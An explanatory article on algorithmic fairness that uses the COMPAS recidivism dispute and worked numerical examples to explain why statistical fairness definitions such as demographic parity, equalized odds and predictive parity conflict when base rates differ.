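# Fairness in automated decisions: conflicting statistical definitions and the limits of defining fairness

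## Automated decisions and the dispute over COMPAS

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when it is fair to let a predictive computer system shape decisions about people. Most of the work concerns systems that help to allocate benefits and burdens. A bank may use software to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, an employer whether a candidate will do well in the job, and a court whether a defendant will commit another crime while awaiting trial. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists all write on the subject, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, they often talk past one another because they have not made clear what they think fairness requires. Much of today's debate grew out of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending.

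### From past records to a decision

The developers of such a system start with records of people whose outcomes they know, such as borrowers who did or did not repay, or defendants who did or did not offend again. They choose which recorded outcome to predict and which facts about each person to use, such as age or the number of earlier convictions. A statistical procedure then finds the combination of those facts that best predicts the outcome in the old records, and the developers apply the resulting formula to people whose outcomes are still unknown.

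The recorded outcome is often a proxy for the one that matters. Stewart (2022) points out in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that new arrests must serve as a proxy for new offences, because police and courts record arrests but nobody has a list of everyone who has committed a crime. Someone who reoffends without being arrested is therefore recorded as not having reoffended.

The formula usually produces a risk score, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the predicted probability of the outcome. It is hard to call such a score right or wrong about one person. If 7 out of 10 people with a score of 0.7 go on to reoffend, the score was accurate for all ten, including the three who did not. To turn a score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, such as 0.5, and treat everyone at or above it as high risk. A lower threshold flags more of the people who will have the outcome, but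 also more of those who will not. In many settings, an official makes the final decision and treats the rating as one consideration among others.

### Counting the errors

Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four cells, based on what the system predicted and what happened. "Positive" here means only that the system predicted the outcome, and a positive prediction is bad for a defendant.

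| | Flagged by the system | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the outcome | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Does not have the outcome | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, (TP + FN) divided by everyone in the group. It does not depend on where anyone sets the threshold. Three other rates do:

- The false positive rate is the share that the system wrongly flags among people who do not have the outcome, FP / (FP + TN).
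- The false negative rate is the share that the system fails to flag among people who do have the outcome, FN / (FN + TP).
- The positive predictive value is the share of people with the outcome among those whom the system flags, TP / (TP + FP).

The COMPAS dispute centers on a difference in how the measures are calculated. To calculate either error rate, one takes the people who had a given outcome and finds the share the system had rated wrongly. To calculate the positive predictive value, one takes the people the system rated high risk and finds the share who reoffended.

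### What ProPublica counted

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sold it to courts, prisons and probation services across the United States. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, judges also saw the scores at sentencing. In 2013, Paul Zilly came before one of these judges, James Babler, for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Zilly had agreed to a plea deal that recommended one year in county jail. Babler looked at Zilly's risk assessment, said it was "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison.

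ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, opened the dispute in May 2016 with its article *Machine Bias*. The article described COMPAS as a set of scores that Northpointe derived from 137 questions, none of them about race. (The company, by then called equivant, later objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.) Leaving race out does not make a score independent of race. Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, told ProPublica that it is difficult to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that omitting them reduces accuracy.

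ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the reporters' method. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 it had scored before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth; in a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. They counted someone as a recidivist if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, the period given in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

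That left 7,214 people with a full two years of records. These are the counts for the Black and white defendants among them, with the rates that follow:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest, higher risk (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, low risk (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, higher risk (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, low risk (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
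| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did have a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely to have been rated low risk. The article gave an example of each error. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, got a score of 8 after picking up a child's bicycle and scooter in the street, and faced no new charges in the next two years. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, got a 3 after shoplifting from a hardware store, and later went to prison for eight years for a warehouse burglary.

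### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe answered that its test was unbiased because it predicted equally well for Black and white defendants. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again within two years. A judge who sees that rating should therefore expect about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. The company did not deny that the error rates differed, but called the pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. According to ProPublica's rejoinder, it also dismissed the error figures as of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. That objection has some merit, because a judge deciding on release has the score but cannot yet know which defendants will stay out of trouble.

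Both sides calculated correctly from the same defendants' records. COMPAS rated 805 Black defendants higher risk who had no new arrest. They made up 45 percent of the 1,795 Black defendants without a new arrest, which is ProPublica's figure. They also made up 37 percent of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher risk, so 37 percent of those ratings were false alarms. For white defendants, the corresponding figures were 23 percent (349 of 1,488) and 41 percent (349 of 854). A white defendant's higher-risk rating was therefore, if anything, slightly more likely to be a false alarm, but among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk.

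Even people who know the case well can easily mix up the denominators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as the share of people predicted to have a trait who do not have it, and ProPublica at one point described its 45 percent as a share of the defendants labeled higher-risk. With that denominator, the comparison would reverse, to 37 percent against 41.

Northpointe complained that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by grouping medium scores with high ones. A lower threshold does raise the rate, since it flags more people, but the gap between Black and white defendants remains at a higher threshold. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the disparity was larger at the cut-off the company preferred. Its earlier analysis had found that when only scores of 8 and above were treated as high risk, Black defendants were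 three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high risk.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later showed a more serious flaw. The reporters had kept too many recidivists in their two-year data, which raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 percent to 45.1. This affects ProPublica's error rates much less than the other side's predictive values. The false positive rate includes only people without a new arrest, so surplus recidivists cannot affect it, and the false negative rate hardly changes if the surplus people had much the same scores as other recidivists. The positive predictive value does change, because it is calculated from people with and without new arrests. With the error rates for all defendants held at their published values, correcting the base rate lowers it from 61 percent to about 52. ProPublica's main comparison therefore still holds, but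 the 63 and 59 percent are probably too high as estimates of how often people rated higher-risk were arrested again.

ProPublica also ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other listed respects. Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk rating than white defendants of the same age group and sex, with similar criminal histories and the same record of later arrests. This result is partly independent confirmation of the gap, since it rules out some explanations for it. But like the error rates, the regression holds later arrests fixed and compares ratings, so it could not have persuaded anyone who agreed with Northpointe that one should hold the rating fixed and compare arrests.

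The statistician Andrew Gelman, whom ProPublica consulted, thought a system like this might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. Academics soon asked whether a better score could satisfy both. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups, working separately, had found that it could not, because Black and white defendants had different base rates. Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, had hoped to fix the problem but proved that it cannot be fixed except in special cases. Broward County continued to use the scores as before. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy and upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016) described the ruling in the *Washington Post* and argued that the technical dispute was at heart about "a subtle ethical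 question".

### An older version of the same conflict

Researchers on educational and employment tests had faced a similar conflict decades earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the history from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education and so brought admissions and hiring tests under scrutiny. Anne Cleary, who worked for a testing company, proposed that a test is biased against a group if it consistently predicts too low a performance for the group's members. Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that selection by a test that meets Cleary's standard can still admit far fewer members of a group than could have succeeded. He wanted the numbers admitted from each group to be in proportion to the numbers able to succeed. In the same year, Richard Darlington proved that the two requirements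 are incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or success is unrelated to group membership.

The choice of fairness rule can greatly change how many applicants from each group are admitted. *Bias in Selection*, Cole's 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, gives an example in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. A given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, but 31 percent of the minority applicants and 50 percent of the majority applicants could succeed. A college that takes the applicants with the highest predicted performance admits 4.5 percent of the minority group and 23.9 percent of the majority. Thorndike's rule raises the minority figure to 13.3 percent. Cole preferred a rule that gives applicants who could succeed the same chance of admission in either group, which raises it to 16.4 percent. Under her rule,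 somewhat more of the admitted students are expected to fail. Across her five examples, the largest drop in the expected success rate of those admitted, compared with a rule that minimises the institution's risk, was from 88 to 81 percent.

If admission is the positive prediction, Cole's rule requires equal false negative rates. By 1976 other test researchers had also defined fairness as equal positive predictive values, the standard Northpointe used forty years later, and as equal false positive and false negative rates, the standard ProPublica used. The work then mostly stopped. The researchers had come to see that each definition depended on a value judgement that statistics could not supply, and in 2001 Cole wrote that there had been "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness" (quoted in Hutchinson and Mitchell). Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*,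 still call the debate unresolved.

People who think a tool like COMPAS is unfair can respond in two ways. Technical mitigation means changing the data, the model, its scores or its thresholds. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, tried this on the Broward data by reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. The positive predictive value rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants and stayed at 59 percent for white defendants, so a higher-risk rating no longer meant nearly the same thing for both. Discursive mitigation means addressing unfairness through reasons and discussion, from consultation before a system is adopted to explanation and appeal afterwards. Zilly, for example, appealed, and his public defender called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, and Judge Babler cut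 the sentence to 18 months. But Chouldechova had to decide which rates to equalise, and a defendant who appeals has to say what was unfair about the score. Both need some view of which of the two statements about COMPAS, if either, describes fairness, and the Broward County figures do not settle that.

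## What the group definitions require

ProPublica and Northpointe both judged COMPAS by comparing two groups, but they compared different statistics. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists eleven criteria that could serve as conditions of fairness, three for risk scores and eight for yes-or-no predictions. An auditor can check any of them knowing only each person's group, what the system predicted and what happened, which is why ProPublica could test COMPAS without seeing its formula. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such definitions "oblivious" because they don't depend on which facts the system used or how it combined them.

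The best-known definitions fall into three families, which differ in whom they compare. Independence compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other. Separation compares people who have the same outcome. Sufficiency compares people who received the same prediction.

### Two groups of 1,000 people

In an invented example, a system predicts some outcome, such as a new arrest, for 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and flags those it rates as high risk. Half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome.

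| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the outcome, flagged (TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Has the outcome, not flagged (FN) | 100 | 40 |
| No outcome, flagged (FP) | 100 | 40 |
| No outcome, not flagged (TN) | 400 | 760 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| Share with the outcome among people not flagged | 20% | 5% |

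In the formulas below, G is a person's group. Y is 1 if the person has the outcome and 0 if not, and F is 1 if the system flags the person and 0 if not. P(F = 1 | G = A) is the share of people in group A whom the system flags. The condition after the bar limits the calculation to people who meet it.

### Independence

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the system to flag the same share of each group:

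P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B)

The example fails this test because 50 percent of group A is flagged and 20 percent of group B. The definition addresses the complaint that a group gets less than its share of a benefit or more than its share of a burden. It best suits hiring and admissions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that law or regulation may call for equal proportions in those settings, but she finds the requirement hard to justify for predictions of reoffending and sets it aside.

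The formula does not include the outcome, and Hardt and his co-authors, following earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others, raise two objections based on this. First, an employer could select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still satisfy the definition by hiring the same share of each. This can happen without malice if the employer has little data on one of the groups. Second, a perfect predictor would not satisfy the definition. It would flag 500 people in A and 200 in B. To flag 350 in each, it would have to pass over 150 people in A who have the outcome and flag 150 in B who do not. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that equal rates can hide biases that cancel out, as when a system favours a group's members on one feature and penalises them on another.

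Demographic parity does not use the outcome, which is an advantage where outcome records are unreliable. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that American police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offences, particularly minor ones such as drug use. Any definition that uses arrests as the outcome reproduces that distortion.

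### Separation

Equalized odds compares people in A with people in B who have the same outcome:

P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

When y is 0, the two sides are the groups' false positive rates. When y is 1, they are the shares of people with the outcome whom the system correctly flags, which is 1 minus the false negative rate. The definition therefore requires each error rate to be the same in both groups, which Chouldechova calls error rate balance. The example meets half of this requirement, since the false negative rate is 20 percent in both groups but the false positive rate is four times as high in A as in B.

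ProPublica's complaint was about unequal error rates. Among defendants who stayed out of trouble, those in one group were much more likely to get a bad rating than those in the other. Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, since a system without errors has equal error rates. Hardt and colleagues also think it gives companies the right incentive. A profit-maximising lender may not find it worthwhile to assess a small group well, and then creditworthy members of that group lose out. If the lender has to equalise the error rates, poor predictions for any group cost it money, and it can collect better data.

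Equal opportunity keeps only half of the requirement. Hardt and colleagues define it for cases where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and F = 1 is the good decision, such as getting one:

P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The definition requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, and it sets no condition for people who would default. Cole's 1972 rule for college admissions has the same form.

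Equal opportunity is meant to protect the chance that someone who deserves the good decision will get it. For a loan, this requires equal false negative rates, and many writers define equal opportunity that way. But when the system flags people as dangerous, the good outcome is no new arrest and the good decision is no flag, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates. Applying the formula unchanged to the worked example would wrongly suggest that equal opportunity is satisfied, because the system flags 80 percent of the people who are rearrested in each group. But among people who are not rearrested, 80 percent in A and 95 percent in B avoid a flag.

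### Sufficiency

Northpointe's standard was predictive parity, which swaps the positions of F and Y in the formula:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B)

Predictive parity requires that the same share of flagged people have the outcome in each group. In the example, that share is 80 percent in both groups. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that the definition can also be written in terms of false alarms, which here make up 20 percent of the flags in each group. Predictive parity answers the complaint that a flag is weaker evidence against members of one group than the other. If it were, an official would have to know a person's group to know how seriously to take the flag. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), compare the positive predictive value to the proportion of people in jail who are innocent, and the false positive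 rate to the proportion of innocent people who are in jail.

Predictive parity is only part of sufficiency, because it applies just to the people the system flagged. In the example, 20 percent of the unflagged people in A have the outcome, compared with 5 percent in B, so not being flagged is less reassuring in A.

Calibration within groups applies to risk scores. Writing S for the score, it requires, for every value s that the system gives out:

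P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

Of the people with a score of 0.7, seven in ten must have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova uses a weaker version, in which the rate must be the same in both groups but need not equal the score. As with predictive parity, the aim is for a score to mean the same thing for everyone.

Suppose the system in the example gave a score of 0.8 to everyone it flagged, 0.2 to the other members of A and 0.05 to the other members of B. These scores are calibrated in both groups. A threshold of 0.5 for everyone produces the flags in the table, with a false positive rate four times as high in A as in B. The scores also fail the version of separation that applies to scores, which requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in both groups. People without the outcome average 0.32 in A and about 0.09 in B.

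Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity either, as Chouldechova points out, because the flagged members of two groups may have different mixes of scores. Suppose that everyone above the threshold has a calibrated score of either 0.9 or 0.7. The positive predictive value is 80 percent in a group where half of these people score 0.9, but 75 percent in a group where only a quarter do, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

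### Who could complain, and about what

Suppose first that a flag harms the person flagged, for example by raising their bail. The people in A who will not be arrested again have the clearest complaint, since the system flags 100 of those 500, compared with 40 of the 800 in B. Members of A might also object that the system flags half their group. One reply is that half the group is later arrested, but that reply depends on how accurate the arrest records are. Flagged people have no complaint based on the flag's predictive value, which is the same in both groups. Someone worried mainly about crime could make the opposite complaint, that the system is too lenient with group A, because a fifth of its unflagged members are later arrested, compared with a twentieth in B.

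*Aequitas* (2018) presents a toolkit for auditing such systems and offers a way to narrow the choice. If the intervention is punitive, the main concern is people the system wrongly flags, so an auditor should compare groups on the false positive rate and on the share of flags that are false alarms. This advice is sensible but does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because ProPublica used one of those measures and Northpointe in effect used the other. The two measures also give different results in the worked example, where the share of false alarms is equal across groups and the false positive rate is not. The toolkit's own audit of COMPAS found a similar conflict when comparing men and women. Their false positive rates were close enough to pass, but the share of false alarms was 1.34 times as high for women as for men.

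Now suppose the outcome is a need for help, and the people the system flags receive it. The numbers stay the same, but the 100 people in A whom the system wrongly flags get help they do not need, which may burden them. In a later version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues give the example of diabetes screening, where a healthy patient still has the inconvenience of a blood test. But the people with the serious complaint are now those who need help and do not get it. They are 20 percent of the people in need in each group, so a person in need has the same chance of getting help in A as in B.

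For assistive programmes, *Aequitas* recommends comparing the false negative rate and the share of people in need among those the system passes over. That share is 20 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B, even though group A gets more of the help. Group B could complain that only 20 percent of its members get help, compared with 50 percent of group A, but that complaint is weak if the figures for need are right.

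The same kind of risk assessment can be used to penalize people or to help them. Chouldechova mentions the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which American federal courts use to decide how to supervise people after a conviction. It is meant to guide efforts to reduce risk, so a high score may bring something closer to a benefit than a penalty. An auditor who does not know what happens to people who are flagged cannot tell which error matters most. Even an auditor who knows this has more than one gap between groups to consider, and when base rates differ, no system can close all of them at once unless it predicts perfectly.

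### Why removing the group label is not enough

One approach to fairness is to keep protected attributes, such as race or sex, out of the data. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, blinding or anti-classification. Corbett-Davies and Goel state it as a rule that two people who are alike in every unprotected attribute must get the same decision. This prevents one kind of unfairness, where the system explicitly counts someone's group against them. But the rule restricts only the system's inputs, while the group definitions set conditions on its outputs.

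Other data can reveal a person's group even when the label is removed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of names on a CV, which can reveal gender, and a browsing history, which can reveal it through a combination of clues. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives geographic location as another example. If the group helps to predict the outcome, a statistical procedure will use such proxies instead of the label, and the flags may hardly change. Developers can try to remove the proxies too. Removing every trace of the group would produce demographic parity, because the system would have no information that could make its flagging rates differ between groups. But removing proxies such as poverty reduces accuracy, as Brennan told ProPublica.

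Ignoring group membership does not equalise error rates either. Hardt and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Asian, Black, Hispanic and white borrowers. If a lender ignored race and applied one cutoff to everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted would be much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not have defaulted. This would violate both equalized odds and equal opportunity.

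Removing the group label from a model can make its scores less well calibrated. When a man and a woman have similar criminal records, the man is usually more likely to commit a violent crime later. Imagine 100 men and 100 women with the same record, of whom 40 men and 20 women reoffend. A score that ignores sex gives all of them 0.3, which is too high for the women and too low for the men. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that judges may then treat women too harshly, and report that Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. In medicine, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes miscalibrated scores that lead doctors to screen too many white patients and too few Asian patients, with worse results for both. Adding the patient's group to the model typically corrects the scores, though the public may not accept this even where it is legal.

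Blinding a system to the group label therefore changes its behavior little if the rest of the data contains strong proxies for that label. If the proxies are weak, the system's scores are likely to be too high for one group and too low for another.

A decision-maker can also discriminate on purpose without using the group label. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example related to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. A bank could score applicants only by where they live, ignoring income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants within each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both groups without using race. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. An auditor who had only each applicant's group, score and outcome would find the scores calibrated, and would have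 to ask what information the bank had ignored to discover the problem.

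## Why the statistical definitions conflict

The group definitions conflict because they all use the same few counts. A group's base rate, positive predictive value and false negative rate together determine its false positive rate. So if two groups have the same predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Groups A and B from the invented example are such a pair. Each has 1,000 members, a positive predictive value of 80 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent, but 500 people in A have the outcome and only 200 in B.

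### One equation for four rates

FPR, FNR and PPV are the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value for a group of N people with base rate p.

1. The group has pN people with the outcome, and the system misses a share FNR of them. So TP = (1 − FNR) × pN.
2. It has (1 − p)N people without the outcome, and the system flags a share FPR of them. So FP = FPR × (1 − p)N.
3. Of the people flagged, a share PPV have the outcome and a share 1 − PPV do not. So FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

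Putting the first two lines into the third and solving for FPR gives the equation at the centre of Chouldechova's paper:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds, or the number of people with the outcome for each person without it. The odds are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

- Group A: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20
- Group B: 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05

The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the false positive rate is four times as high in A only because the odds are four times as high.

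Suppose someone equalizes the false positive rates by raising B's to 20 percent, without changing its false negative rate. The system then wrongly flags 160 of the 800 people in B who don't have the outcome, and still correctly flags 160 of the 200 who do. B's positive predictive value falls from 80 percent to 50 percent, while A's stays at 80 percent. To keep B's at 80 percent with 160 false positives, the system would need 640 true positives, but only 200 people in B have the outcome.

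Lowering A's false positive rate to 5 percent works no better. That allows 25 false positives in A, so keeping the predictive value at 80 percent allows only 100 true positives. The system would miss 400 of the 500 people in A who have the outcome, a false negative rate of 80 percent, compared with 20 percent in B. A more accurate system might cut A's false positives to 25 and still find 400 of the 500, but then the predictive value would be 94 percent in A and 80 percent in B.

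In ProPublica's COMPAS figures, the odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. With the same predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, COMPAS would still have had a false positive rate 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest (72 percent, against 52 percent for white defendants), and its slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants only partly offset this. Northpointe was therefore right that predictive parity leads to some gap of this kind. But the equation doesn't justify preferring predictive parity, since it also shows that equal error rates lead to unequal predictive values. It holds whatever the reason for the difference in base rates. If police arrest one group more often for the same offences, the group's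 recorded base rate rises, and the conflict is the same as if the group had committed more offences.

Chouldechova also calculated how a difference in false positive rates could affect sentencing. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average sentences of people who do not reoffend differ between groups by that amount times the difference in false positive rates. If each higher-risk rating added one year, the COMPAS rates of 45 and 23 percent would give Black defendants with no new arrest sentences about eleven weeks longer, on average, than those of white defendants with no new arrest.

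### Flagging the same share of each group

Demographic parity also conflicts with accuracy. To match A's flagging rate of 50 percent, the system must flag 500 people in B, where only 200 have the outcome, so it wrongly flags at least 300. B's positive predictive value is then at most 40 percent, and its false positive rate is at least 37.5 percent (300 of 800). If the system matches B's rate instead, it flags only 200 people in A and misses at least 300 of the 500 who have the outcome.

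### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's equation applies to flags, and a score calibrated within groups can still produce flags with unequal predictive values. The first version of Chouldechova's paper, from October 2016, overlooked this and treated equal predictive value as a consequence of calibration. The 2017 version corrected the mistake. A conflict involving calibrated scores therefore needs its own proof, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, supplied. They considered three conditions:

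- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The two conditions on averages, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class, extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

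Their proof starts from the fact that a group's calibrated scores average to its base rate. Suppose 100 people in a group have a score of 0.7. Their scores add up to 70, and by calibration 70 of them have the outcome. The same holds at every other score, so the group's scores add up to the number of people in it with the outcome. In the earlier example, 500 people in group A had a score of 0.8 and 500 had 0.2, so the scores add up to 500. In group B, 200 people had 0.8 and 800 had 0.05, so the scores add up to 200.

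Now let L be the average score of people without the outcome, and H the average score of people with it. The group's overall average is a weighted mix of the two, and it must equal the base rate:

(1 − p) × L + p × H = p

This rearranges to

L = p/(1 − p) × (1 − H)

L is the average amount by which the score is too high for people without the outcome, and 1 − H is the average amount by which it is too low for people with it. Under calibration, the ratio of L to 1 − H equals the odds of the outcome. In A the odds are 1, so L and 1 − H are equal, at 0.32 each. In B the odds are 0.25, so L is a quarter of 1 − H, with L at 0.0875 and 1 − H at 0.35.

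If both groups have the same L and the same H, then L must equal both 1 − H and a quarter of 1 − H. Both equations hold only if L is 0 and H is 1. Everyone without the outcome then has a score of 0 and everyone with it has a score of 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would not conflict.

When two groups have the same base rate, a system can meet all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three, but that score can't distinguish people who will have the outcome from those who won't. Now suppose half of each group has the outcome, and the system predicts perfectly in the first group but gives everyone in the second a score of 0.5. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but people without the outcome have an average score of 0 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

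The proof uses only scores and outcomes, so it also applies to a judge's or a loan officer's estimates. Collecting more data or choosing a different statistical method does not remove the conflict unless it makes prediction perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

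### What the theorem leaves possible

Calibration can coexist with equal false positive and false negative rates in the final decisions, although people often summarise the theorem as proving that calibration and equal error rates are incompatible. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, a blog post about the theorem, gives a counterexample with two groups of 50, in which 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second have the outcome. The system flags everyone with the outcome, plus 2 of the 10 people without it in the first group and 8 of the 40 in the second. Both groups therefore have a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 20 percent.

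The scores can still be calibrated if each flagged person in the high-rate group gets a score of 40/42, or about 0.95, each flagged person in the other group gets 10/18, or about 0.56, and everyone else gets 0. A threshold of 0.5 for everyone then produces exactly those flags. The balance conditions fail, as the theorem requires, because people with the outcome have an average score of about 0.95 in one group and 0.56 in the other. The flags also fail predictive parity. But the scores are calibrated and the decisions have equal error rates. In practice, achieving both takes luck or adjustment, because the combinations of error rates that a score can achieve usually differ between groups.

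Weakening calibration does not remove the conflict with the balance conditions. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, replaced calibration with base rate tracking, which requires only that the average score differ from the base rate by the same amount in each group. Their example has six people, three in each of two groups. Two people in the first group have the outcome, and one in the second does. Scores of 2/3 for everyone in the first group and 1/3 for everyone in the second are calibrated. Adding 1/6 to every score gives 5/6 and 1/2, which are no longer calibrated but still track the base rates.

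The average score minus the base rate is (1 − p) × L + p × H − p, which equals L − p × (L + 1 − H). If L and H are the same in both groups, this difference can be the same in both, as base rate tracking requires, only if the base rates are equal or L + 1 − H is zero, which again means perfect prediction. Calibration can be seen as partly a demand for accuracy and only partly a demand for equal treatment. Base rate tracking drops much of the accuracy requirement, but the conflict remains.

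Stewart and colleagues also warn that writers use "equalised odds" in two senses. Some mean that, among people with the same outcome, each group has the same average score, as in the Kleinberg theorem. Others mean the stricter condition that, among those people, every score is equally common in each group. A proof that the averages cannot match also rules out the stricter condition.

### Any two of the three families

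Independence, separation and sufficiency also conflict in pairs. Smola and Smola prove all three cases for a yes-or-no outcome and identify the scores that escape. When base rates differ, these are the only ones:

| Definitions | Scores that satisfy both |
| --- | --- |
| Independence and separation | Only scores unrelated to the outcome, such as a lottery |
| Separation and sufficiency | Only scores that predict the outcome perfectly |
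| Independence and sufficiency | None |

Independence and separation conflict when p differs between groups. The system flags a share of each group equal to p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, or FPR + p × (1 − FNR − FPR). If both groups have the same error rates, as separation requires, a difference in p makes their flagged shares differ, which violates independence. The only exception is when 1 − FNR equals FPR, which means the system flags people with the outcome as often as people without it.

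*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of such a system. A bank preselects mortgage applicants whom it expects to repay on time. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay, and the bank preselects 600 of them along with 1,200 of the 4,000 who would not. Of 2,000 young workers, 200 would repay, and the bank preselects 60 of them along with 540 of the 1,800 who would not. In each group, the bank preselects 30 percent of those who would repay and 30 percent of those who would not, and so 30 percent of the group overall. This satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but the selection is no more accurate than choosing at random. The paper recommends checking for a difference in base rates before using demographic parity, which many legal and professional frameworks rely on.

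The Kleinberg proof can be applied to separation and sufficiency by replacing each score with the share of people at that score who have the outcome. Sufficiency makes that share the same in both groups, so the new score is calibrated. The new score also satisfies separation, so by the Kleinberg proof, it must predict the outcome perfectly. The original scores need not be 0 and 1, since a score of 0.9 for everyone with the outcome and 0.1 for everyone without it also satisfies both definitions.

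Independence and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ between groups. Under sufficiency, if each score is replaced with the outcome rate among the people who receive it, the new scores average to the base rate in each group. Independence would make those averages equal, which contradicts the difference in base rates. Even a perfect predictor cannot satisfy both, because it violates independence, also called demographic parity.

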